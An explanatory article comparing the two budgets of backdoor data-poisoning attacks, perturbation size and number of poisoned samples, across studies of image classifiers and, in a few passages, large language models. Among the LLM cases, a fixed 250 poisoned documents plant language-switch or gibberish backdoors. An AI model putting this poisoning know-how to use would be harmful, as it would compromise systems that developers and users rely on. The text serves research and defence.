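# Perturbation size and number of poisoned samples in backdoor attacks

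## What are the two budgets of a backdoor attack, and how are they measured?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but do what the attacker wants when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the model's training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Researchers have since planted backdoors in face recognition systems, malware detectors and large language models.

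A backdoor attacker has two budgets. One is the size of the change the attacker can make to an input, since an obvious change is likely to be noticed. The other is the number of poisoned samples the attacker can get into the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test inputs. The size limit can therefore apply to both the training samples and the inputs given to the finished model. Researchers state both budgets in several units, some of which look identical but measure different things.

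### One stamped photograph

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs for testing image classifiers. Its training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 for each of ten classes such as birds, dogs and airplanes. Suppose an attacker picks "bird" as the target class, the label that the backdoor should produce. The attacker takes 75 training images at random, adds a 3×3-pixel black-and-white pattern to a corner of each, and relabels them all "bird". Someone else then trains a classifier on the whole training set in the usual way.

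All 75 poisoned images have the corner pattern and the label "bird", though the rest of the image usually shows something else. Nothing in the other 49,925 images links the pattern to any class. The classifier therefore learns the pattern as a sign of "bird", alongside beaks and feathers. When the attacker later adds the pattern to a photograph of a horse, the classifier labels it "bird", although it labels the same photograph "horse" without the pattern.

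Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, ran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images were enough to plant a working backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses much the same design, with a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner and a changed label, and poisons 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set.

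### Scoring an attack

The main score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For image classifiers, Turner and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true class of x ≠ target ],

where x is a test image, T stamps the trigger on it and f is the trained model. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfectly healthy classifier would score about 10% on a ten-class test set, simply because a tenth of the stamped photographs really do show birds.

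Attacks are also scored on clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs it to stay high because a user who tests the model on held-out data will reject it if the accuracy is poor. Gu and colleagues measured both scores for a classifier of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger and every possible pair of true digit and target digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user's ordinary test set, which contains no triggers, would not have revealed the attack. Error on triggered images, counted against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%, so the ASR was at least 99.91%.

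The definition of a successful attack varies slightly between studies. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition and counted a success only when the model gave the target person a probability above 0.85. This is stricter than requiring only that the target be the model's top prediction. They also checked that a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, did not activate the backdoor.

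ASR and clean accuracy need different definitions for language models, which produce text and have no fixed list of classes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs in which the language switches, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which it does not. This version of clean accuracy does not measure whether the model's answers are right. For another backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, they measured perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

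### Labels and knowledge

The horse with the label "bird" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes labels to the target class. Anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed how easily such mistakes can expose the attack. They hid 100 mislabeled images among 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 most suspicious.

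In clean-label poisoning the labels look correct, so an attacker whose target class is "bird" can add the trigger only to images of birds. There are no wrong labels to expose the attack, but the model can recognise a bird without the trigger and so may not learn it. Clean-label attackers therefore often add a second, fainter change that makes the image harder to recognise, and this change needs its own size limit.

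Attackers also differ in what they know about the finished model. A white-box attacker can read its weights and calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the output. A query-based black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just the predicted label. A transfer attacker develops an attack on substitute models and then applies it to the real target, hoping it works there too.

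These terms are not used consistently. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls partial knowledge "gray-box". Chen and colleagues call their poisoning "black-box" because the attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor the rest of the training data. Their label describes what the attacker knows before training. The same attacker can easily learn much more later, for example if the developer publishes the weights.

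### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, here scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Subtracting the original image from the changed one gives a list v of 3,072 differences. A norm measures the size of v as a single number, and a norm bound is the largest value of that number the attacker is allowed.

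Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms in common use:

- ℓ0 counts how many places changed, however much they changed. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everybody uses the name.) Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a change to the red, green and blue of one pixel counts once.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root, √(v₁² + v₂² + … ).
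- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference, max |vᵢ|. It puts no limit on how many values change.

An ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to 0.05, about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale that image files use. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 size is √(3,072 × 0.05²) = 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. Under an ℓ2 bound of 2, a perturbation spread evenly over all the values can change each one by up to 2/√3,072, or about 0.036.

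For a change spread over the whole image, then, the ℓ2 bound of 2 is the tighter of the two. But it also lets an attacker push four values all the way from 0 to 1, because √4 = 2, and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 forbids that outright. Neither bound contains the other. A few cases worked out in all three norms show how far they can disagree:

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
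|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square turns from black to white | 9 | 5.20 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 0.05 | 1,024 | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| Every value moves by 0.036 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.036 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 0.021 | 1,024 | 1.18 | 0.021 |
| 3×3 pattern shifts its pixels by 16 steps out of 255 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.063 |

The black-to-white square covers less than 1% of the image but has the largest ℓ2 size in the table. Whether it is also the easiest to notice depends on the picture and the viewer. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Studies of patch triggers often report the patch's share of the image area instead of a norm. In *SoK* (2023), Abad, Tajalli and colleagues collected the settings of earlier papers and found patches ranging from a single pixel to a quarter of the image.

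Two ℓ2 bounds can be compared directly only if they use the same pixel scale and image size. Turner and colleagues use a bound of 300 on pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 1.18, which is smaller than a bound of 2. Spread evenly over a 32×32 colour picture, it changes each value by about 0.021, or about five steps out of 255. ℓ2 size also grows with the number of values in the image. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 size of about 19.4, seven times what the same change gives in a 32×32 picture.

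These measures of perturbation size are hard to apply to text because the trigger in a language model is usually a string of characters, and there is no natural sense in which a word changes by 0.05. Studies of language models therefore provide far more evidence about the number of poisoned samples than about perturbation size.

### Four changes that a bound may limit

Attackers can alter an image at four different points in an attack, and a published bound often covers just one of them.

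The hidden change to a poisoned training image belongs to clean-label attacks. Turner and colleagues start with a genuine photograph x from the target class and its correct label y, and look for the nearby image that a separately trained classifier finds hardest:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label, and ε is the bound. They chose ε = 300 in ℓ2, or 1.18 when pixel values are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, because all the images they inspected still matched their labels at that size. They add the trigger after this step, so the bound does not cover it. On the 0–1 scale, a 3×3 pattern at full strength can add an ℓ2 change of up to 5.2, more than four times the bound.

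A backdoor attack uses the same trigger pattern in training and at test time, but the strength can differ. The training trigger may need to be fainter because somebody may inspect the training images, while nobody may be watching at test time. Turner and colleagues tried a training trigger that shifts pixels by only 16 steps out of 255, and also tested the model with the full-strength pattern. Chen and colleagues blended a picture of glasses k into a face x as α·k + (1 − α)·x, which changes each covered value by α·(k − x), and so by at most α of the full pixel range. They set α to 0.2 in the poisoned training images, which makes the glasses hard to see, and to 1 in the attack itself, which is equivalent to wearing them. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this separation, in which the training trigger varies in strength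 and the test trigger stays fixed.

An attacker may also adjust the trigger after the model is finished, for instance when a defender has repaired the model and the original trigger no longer works. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) limits this adjustment to an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 or an ℓ2 size of 2. The limit applies only to the adjustment, so if the original trigger already changes a pixel value by 0.2, the total change can reach 0.25, far more than 0.05. The adjustment is also a universal perturbation, meaning that the same change has to work on many different images.

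Converting units therefore helps only once it is clear what each bound applies to. An ℓ2 bound of 1.18 on a hidden change and an ℓ2 bound of 2 on a later adjustment are on the same scale, but they limit different changes made at different times.

### Two meanings of "number of poisoned samples"

The budget of a backdoor attack usually means the poison count, which is the number of poisoned samples the attacker places in the training data. These samples shape the model's weights. Chen and colleagues define the count as n poisoned samples added to N clean ones, with n much smaller than N.

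An attacker who adjusts a trigger after training also needs optimisation samples. The attacker tries a candidate adjustment on a batch of triggered images, checks how many the model classifies as the target class, improves the adjustment and tries again. Because training is over, these samples affect the perturbation but not the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues poison 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10), then give the attacker 1,000 samples for the search, and they call both kinds "poisoned samples".

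Confusing the poison count with the number of optimisation samples reverses the meaning of some results. Suppose a graph's horizontal axis is labelled "number of poisoned samples" and the ASR hardly rises along it. If the axis shows the poison count, a little poisoning does nearly as much damage as a lot, so a defender who catches half of the poisoned data gains very little. If it shows optimisation samples, the amount of poisoning was fixed throughout the experiment. The flat line then means that extra samples barely help the attacker's search, which favours the defender, but it doesn't show how much poisoned data a backdoor needs.

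### One count, many fractions

Papers often report the poison count as a fraction, whose value depends on the denominator. The 75 images of the CIFAR-10 example are 0.15% of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues mostly give the same number as 1.5%, because in their clean-label attacks all poisoned images come from one class of 5,000. A reader who compares the 1.5% with another paper's whole-set figure will be off by a factor of ten.

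The gap between the poisoned share of the whole training set and the poisoned share of the target class can be much wider. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images for a training set of some 600,000, or roughly 0.008%. But that set covers 1,283 people, an average of around 470 photographs each, so 50 extra images under one name would make up about a tenth of the images with that label.

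Smaller differences come from how attackers insert the samples. Gu and colleagues add stamped copies and keep the originals, whereas *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* describes altering the selected images. If the stamped copies equal 50% of the original set, they make up a third of the enlarged set. The poisoned fractions range from 0.5% to 50% in the papers that Abad and colleagues compared.

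For language models, the poisoning rate is usually measured as a share of training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Souly and colleagues placed the same 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, in the pretraining data of models of different sizes. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The second share is about 22 times smaller because developers train larger models on more text. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the larger model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

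## How does the size of a perturbation affect backdoors in image classifiers?

Backdoors in image classifiers generally work better when the attacker can make larger changes, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, quadrupling the allowed change to the training images raised the attack success rate by about four percentage points. In another, doubling the strength of the trigger raised it from 14% to 86%. The two studies limited different changes and trained their models differently, so both results can be right.

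### Why correctly labelled poison needs a hidden change

Clean-label poisoning rarely works if the attacker only adds the trigger to images of the target class. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped the usual corner pattern on 1,250 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in the target class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method works on CIFAR-10 only when a very large share of the target class is poisoned, such as 70%.

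Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, and the examples it gets wrong cause the largest adjustments. A network that already recognises a bird by its beak and feathers therefore learns little from a pattern stamped in the corner of the image. A hidden change to the image makes the bird hard to recognise, so the pattern becomes the simplest way to get the label right.

Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on ordinary images, and often lower. Without it, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training, although the network did well on ordinary test photographs, so the network was labelling the poisoned images almost entirely by the trigger.

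The effect of a perturbation depends on its kind as well as its size. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned images, a little noise helped the attack and a lot hurt it. They suggest that heavy noise wipes out the picture's content, so the network can fit the training data with only a weak link between trigger and label. That link is then too weak to override the content of a clear image at test time. Adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to mislead a network, instead add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them.

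### Two attacks that respond differently to the bound

Turner and colleagues varied the bound on this hidden change and kept the trigger at full strength. When the target class was "airplane", larger bounds gave a higher ASR. With their chosen ℓ2 bound of 300 on the 0–255 scale, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Without the hidden change, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

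Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, also limited only the hidden change, but got a very different result. In their attack the training images never contain the trigger at all. The attacker takes a photograph t from the target class, say a dog, and a photograph from another class, say a bus, with a small coloured patch pasted on it. Call the patched bus s. The attacker then looks for an image z that solves

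minimise ‖f(z) − f(s)‖² over all z with ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where f(z) is the list of numbers by which a known neural network represents z internally. The result looks like the dog to a person and like the patched bus to the network. A classifier that learns to call such images "dog" will later tend to call a real patched bus "dog" as well.

Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The victim kept the known network frozen and trained only a new final layer to tell the two classes apart. With just two classes, every misclassified bus is a success for the attacker, so the ASR is 100% minus the accuracy on patched buses. In the standard setting, the bound was 16 steps out of 255, the patch measured 30×30 pixels on a 224×224 image, and the attacker added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The ASR was 56%. Saha and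 colleagues then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting varied | Values | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the hidden change (steps out of 255) | 8, 16, 32 | 54%, 56%, 58% |
| Side of the patch (pixels) | 15, 30, 60 | 37%, 56%, 88% |
| Poison count | 50, 100, 200, 400 | 40%, 56%, 70%, 79% |

The perturbation bound made almost no difference. Results varied between class pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points or more, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Patch size and the number of poisoned samples both had large effects, although part of the gain from the largest patch may have come from it covering the object in the image.

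Saha's results most likely differ from Turner and colleagues' because Saha's attacker knows in advance exactly how the victim's network will represent each image. The hidden change only has to move the dog photograph close to the patched bus in that fixed representation. If eight steps per pixel value are enough, allowing a larger change helps little. Turner's victim trains a whole network from scratch, so its representation forms during training. The attacker can only make the images generally hard to learn from, and a larger change makes them harder to learn from.

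Another experiment by Saha and colleagues fits this reading. When the victim retrained three layers instead of one, so that part of the representation could shift, the ASR fell from about 50% to 35%. The attack must fail at some point as the bound approaches zero, but they did not test bounds below eight steps, so the table does not show where.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, showed that an attacker can keep the hidden change small without relying on frozen features. They limited it to an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, placed no norm bound on the test patch, and had the victim train from scratch. Their method works on gradients, the directions in which training pushes a network's weights. The attacker would like to train the network on patched dogs with the label "cat", but can't change labels. So the attacker alters real cat photographs until they push the weights in nearly the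 same direction. The method minimises

1 − cos(g_poison, g_attack),

where g_poison is the gradient from the altered cats, g_attack is the gradient from the mislabelled patched dogs, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. Because the gradients change as the network learns, the attacker also retrains a substitute network several times along the way.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 25% with 50 poisoned images, 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500, which is 1% of the training set. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. These success rates were measured only on images from one chosen class, such as dogs, while Turner's were measured on images from all nine non-target classes, so the two are not directly comparable.

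### When the limit covers the trigger too

All three of these attacks can use a conspicuous patch at test time. The attack in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a faint pattern over the whole image, with the same ℓ∞ bound in training and at test time. With a bound of 16/255 and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR was 93%, 91% and 90% on three standard network designs. All 500 poisoned images came from the target class and made up a tenth of it.

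They then varied the bound and the poison fraction together. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the ASR was:

| ℓ∞ bound on training and test trigger | 0.6% of training set poisoned | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14% | 33% | 47% |
| 16/255 | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| 24/255 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Doubling the perturbation bound from 8/255 to 16/255 at the lowest poison fraction added 72 points, while more than tripling the fraction at 8/255 added 33 points. At bounds of 24/255 and above, increasing either the bound or the fraction added almost nothing.

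The ASR also rose sharply between 8/255 and 16/255 on datasets other than CIFAR-10, although the level it reached at 16/255 depended on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with many more classes, the ASR with 0.8% of images poisoned was 9% at 8/255, 82% at 16/255 and 99% at 32/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 22%, 79% and 99% at the same perturbation sizes with 2% poisoned.

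Yu and colleagues also re-ran older attacks, including Narcissus, under the same rule, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. For Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues computed a trigger that already pushes a substitute network towards the target class, whereas earlier clean-label attackers picked an arbitrary pattern and then worked to make the network learn it. Computing the trigger requires only examples of the target class and public images of a similar kind, such as other people's faces for a face recognition model. In 2022 Zeng and colleagues reported an ASR of 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet after poisoning 0.05% of the training data, where earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72%. They bounded the change to the training images, but according to Yu and colleagues the method needs a magnified trigger at test time.

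| Attack on ResNet-18 | Both triggers within 8/255 | Within 16/255 | Within 32/255 | Attack's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 12% | 22% | 80% | 96% |
| Saha and colleagues | 26% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Souri and colleagues | 29% | 70% | 99% | 71% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 16% | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| Yu and colleagues | 33% | 93% | 99% | 93% |

Saha and colleagues had found that the bound hardly mattered. In the second row, however, the ASR of their method rose from 26% to 99% as the bound increased. Here the test trigger was held to the same bound, and the attacker did not know the victim network. Both conditions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

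The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Yu and colleagues had to turn patch triggers into a faint pattern that those attacks were never designed for, and they gave every attacker only small substitute networks. These restrictions can weaken an attack severely. On Tiny-ImageNet, the re-run of Narcissus reached 2% at 16/255, even with 0.8% of the data poisoned. The results for Sleeper Agent are also inconsistent, at 70% in one table and 61% in another for the same setting. The re-runs do support the conclusion that several high scores from 2019 to 2022 depended on a strong test trigger.

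These networks also had no defences. When Yu and colleagues tested their attack at 16/255 against six existing defences, the ASR dropped from 93% to between 12% and 40%. When they adapted the attack to four of the defences, the ASR rose to between 34% and 66%.

### Learned triggers that are too faint to work

Yu and colleagues tested whether networks with a low ASR at a tight bound had learned the trigger. They showed the poisoned networks the trigger with no photograph underneath. At 8/255 with 0.6% of the data poisoned, ResNet-18 assigned 80% of these bare triggers to the target class, but the ASR on triggered photographs was only 14%. With 2% poisoned, the two figures were 98% and 47%.

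So the network had largely learned the trigger. On a real photograph, however, the object usually influences the prediction more than the faint trigger does. A larger trigger at test time has more influence, so the attack works better even if the network learns nothing more.

The experiments by Turner and colleagues with faint training triggers support the same conclusion. After training with the faint 16-step corner pattern, the full-strength pattern raised the ASR at test time to essentially 100% wherever the faint pattern had achieved more than 20%. If defenders inspect the training data but not the test inputs, an attacker therefore loses much less attack success than the faint-trigger scores suggest.

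Fainter training triggers required more poisoned samples. For the "dog" class, the fainter patterns failed with 75 poisoned images and worked with 300 or more. At 300 images, the ASR rose steadily as the strength went from 16 to 64 steps, then stayed about level up to 255.

A stronger pattern doesn't help if training hides it. Developers often crop and flip training images at random to make a model less sensitive to framing. This made a full-strength pattern in one corner almost useless. Placing copies in all four corners kept some part of the trigger visible at all times, and the attack then worked better than it had without cropping and flipping.

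### What a small trigger has to achieve

Yu and colleagues designed their trigger from a mathematical analysis of what makes a clean-label backdoor carry over from the training data to new images. Let α be the poisoned share of the target class, N the number of training images and e the network's error rate on the poisoned training set. For networks of a fixed size they proved that, with high probability,

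error on new clean images ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · e + O(1/√N).

The last term shrinks as the training set grows. When a tenth of the target class is poisoned, the factor in front of e is about 4.2. A network that fits a large poisoned training set almost perfectly will therefore also do well on clean images, so ordinary accuracy tests won't expose the attack.

A second result covers triggered images. If L is the average loss on the poisoned training set, then, leaving out constants and some small terms,

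share of triggered images that escape the target class ≲ L/α.

This holds only for triggers that meet three conditions:

- A network trained on clean data should fail to recognise target-class images once they carry the trigger. This is the same idea as Turner's hidden change.
- The trigger should look similar from one image to the next.
- It should be what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern so regular that even a very simple classifier can separate images with it from images without it.

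A larger trigger can satisfy the two inequalities more easily, so the norm bound matters even though it appears in neither. The experiments support this. At 16/255 with 1% poisoning, a pattern that only misleads a clean network reached an ASR of 22%, one that is only a shortcut reached 30%, and a combination of the two reached 93%. Random noise, the same on every image, reached only 12%. At 32/255, random noise reached 99%, the same as the designed trigger, so careful design helps a lot only when the bound is tight.

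### Patch size against poison fraction

The clean-label studies measure size mainly by how much each pixel changes. When an attacker can change labels and paste on a solid patch, size usually means the patch's area. Abad and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of this kind, training more than 11,000 backdoored models. They used square patches whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, and poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the whole training set. They used the same patch in training and at test time. For most of the models, they retrained only the last layer of an existing network and some layers that rescale its internal values.

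They concluded that patch size contributes more to the ASR than the poison fraction does. In one setting with 1% of samples poisoned, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's side raised the ASR of a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. In another, a larger patch raised the ASR of GoogLeNet, an older classifier, from around 10% to more than 80%. Poisoning more samples could raise the ASR sharply with the smallest patches but made almost no difference with the largest.

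The comparison is reasonably fair, since the largest patch has four times the area of the smallest and the highest poison fraction is four times the lowest. But the lowest fraction tested was 0.5%, which is 250 images on CIFAR-10. If a large patch already brings the ASR close to 100% at that fraction, adding more poisoned images can't raise it much further. The finding that the fraction stops mattering therefore applies only to fractions of at least 0.5%, and a large patch may still need some minimum number of poisoned samples.

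Covering more of the image doesn't always make a trigger stronger, either. Abad and colleagues also tested two attacks that alter the whole image very slightly, one by hiding a coded message in it and the other by warping it. The success of these faint triggers depended heavily on the fraction of data poisoned. With 0.5% poisoned, the hidden message reached an ASR of at most 50% and the warping 12%. With 2% poisoned, they reached 90% and 59%, while patches reached 99%.

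A patch's position could also cancel out the effect of its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, patches in the middle of the image worked, but those in a corner mostly had an attack success rate near zero, and even the largest green patch reached only about 40% in a corner. Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where objects tend to appear in that dataset's photographs.

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, varied the opacity of the pattern instead of its area. They blended patterns over whole images and poisoned 5% or 10% of the target class. More opaque patterns could be much more effective, but the most effective ones were clearly visible to people. They argue that such attacks remain a danger for large datasets because people can inspect only a tiny fraction of the images.

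### Models that resist small triggers

How large a trigger needs to be also depends on the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily different classifiers pick up a backdoor by introducing the poisoned data gradually. They trained each classifier to minimise

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω(w).

Here w denotes the classifier's weights and Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty is called regularisation, and it keeps the classifier simple. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number β sets how much the poisoned data count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images as β increases. A steep drop near β = 0 means that the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned data have very little influence.

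Cinà and colleagues doubled the side of the trigger patch from 3 to 6 pixels on handwritten digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10. On a set of larger photographs, they raised the maximum intensity of a whole-image pattern from 10 (almost imperceptible) to 75. In each case, the same kind of trigger appeared in training and at test time. Classifiers, especially flexible ones, learned the backdoor faster when the trigger was larger or more visible. Strongly regularised classifiers learned it slowly, because they would have had to become more complex to fit it.

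With some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but hardly learned the backdoor. The range of these settings, which a defender would want to use, shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible. Regularisation therefore protects best against small triggers. These experiments used simple two-class classifiers, and such settings may be harder to find in large networks. When Cinà and colleagues tested two neural networks with 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR ranged from 42% for the smaller network after brief training to 81% for the larger one after longer training. With 15% poisoned, it was between 88% and 95% in every case.

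Truong and colleagues did find that regularisation can substantially weaken a backdoor in a neural network. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise flowers, with a black square as the trigger, and compared four kinds of regularisation. One, which controls how much the network's internal representations of different classes overlap, cut the average ASR from 82% to 51% while slightly reducing clean accuracy. Another gave no such reduction in ASR. The trigger stayed the same size throughout, so its effectiveness depended heavily on the defender's choice of regularisation.

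### Does the type of norm matter?

An attacker can spread a change thinly over the whole image or concentrate it in a few pixels. Finding out which works better would require an experiment that fixes the total distortion, for instance at a given ℓ2 size, and varies only its distribution. None of these studies did this. Turner and colleagues tried more than one norm for the hidden change, but the bounds allowed different amounts of distortion. On a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ∞ bound of 16 steps permits an ℓ2 change of up to 887 on the 0–255 scale, about three times their ℓ2 bound of 300.

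The closest comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested random triggers of both kinds on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned. One kind shifted every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. The other turned a fixed set of randomly chosen pixels black. The ℓ2 sizes below are on the 0–1 scale, and those for the blackened pixels assume that the pixels started at medium brightness:

| Random trigger | Approximate ℓ2 size | ASR on ResNet-18 |
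|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 16/255 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Every value shifts by 32/255 | 7.0 | 99% |
| 200 pixels turn black | 12 | 59% |
| 300 pixels turn black | 15 | 94% |

The spread-out trigger at 32/255 beat both concentrated triggers, even though its ℓ2 size was about half of theirs. This suggests that spreading a change out can be more efficient, but the triggers also have different patterns, and one pattern may be easier for a network to detect.

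Truong and colleagues found that the choice of pattern can greatly affect the ASR. On CIFAR-10, a wave pattern at 10% opacity gave a ResNet-50 an ASR of 90%, compared with 74% for a solid black square. On the flower photographs, the square had the higher ASR, at 75% compared with 24% for the wave.

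## Does the number of poisoned samples matter, or their share of the data?

The number of poisoned samples usually matters much more than their share of the training data. In one set of experiments on a language model, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor, whether the training set had 1,000 samples or 100,000. Attackers who need only a fixed number of samples don't have to add more as developers train larger models on more text, and a larger dataset gives them more places to slip those samples in. But most of the evidence comes from simple backdoors, and extra clean data does weaken some other kinds of poisoning.

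### From percentages to counts

Researchers long stated the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training set. In 2017, Chen and colleagues objected that most earlier work assumed a large share, such as 20%, which would be 120,000 images in their own dataset of about 600,000 face photographs. They looked instead for the smallest number of poisoned samples that would make an attack succeed.

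The number of poisoned images needed depended on what the backdoor had to do. Five were enough to make the model mistake one particular person for the target in all ten repetitions. A backdoor that had to work on anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses needed more. With 57 poisoned images, the ASR was around 90% for purple sunglasses but only 7% for large black-framed glasses blended faintly into the training images. With 577, it passed 90% for every pair of glasses tested.

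These results show that a small number of poisoned images can work in a large dataset. They don't show that the number of poisoned images matters rather than their share, because Chen and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data in their main experiments. The total of 600,000 images also doesn't indicate how often the trigger appeared in training, because the researchers balanced the training by drawing 90 images of each person in every pass through the data. If the 57 poisoned images made up about a tenth of the images labeled as the target person, they would supply nine or ten of that person's 90. Adding photographs of the target person would lower that figure, but adding photographs of other people would not change it.

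### The same percentage in datasets of different sizes

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether poisoning 1% of a small dataset has the same effect as poisoning 1% of a large one. They started with 5 poisoned images in a training set of 500 and increased both numbers proportionally to 500 in 50,000, the full CIFAR-10 training set. They used the backdoor attacks of Turner and colleagues and of Saha and colleagues, and two triggerless attacks, feature collision and convex polytope. The triggerless attacks make a model misclassify a particular image without altering that image.

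| Poisoned images / training set | Turner's backdoor | Saha's backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 6% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30% | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68% | 62% | 80% | 43% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92% | 53% | 78% | 26% |

Most of these success rates have a standard error of between four and seven points, so the large changes are real. With 1% of the data poisoned, Turner's attack almost always failed in a training set of 20,000 samples and almost always worked in one of 50,000. The convex polytope attack became less successful as the training set grew. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that attacks tested on datasets of different sizes can't be compared by percentage alone. Some researchers have since stopped using percentages. *Pmeta-TLA*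 (2026), a study of backdoors in speech classifiers, reports only the number of poisoned samples because the poisoning rate varies between datasets.

The table still doesn't show that the number of poisoned images determines how well an attack works. Turner's attack may have improved because it had more poisoned images, or because the victim in that test trains a network from scratch, which gives a better network with 50,000 images than with 20,000. For the convex polytope attack, the number of poisoned images can't be the main explanation, since success fell from 100% to 26% while that number rose a hundredfold.

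In two further experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, attacks with the same number of poisoned images succeeded less often when the training set contained more clean images. In both, the victim trained only the last layer of a network that had already learned from other photographs. With 250 poisoned images in a training set of 2,500, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time and convex polytope 49%. With 250 in a training set of 25,000, the rates were 14% and 2%.

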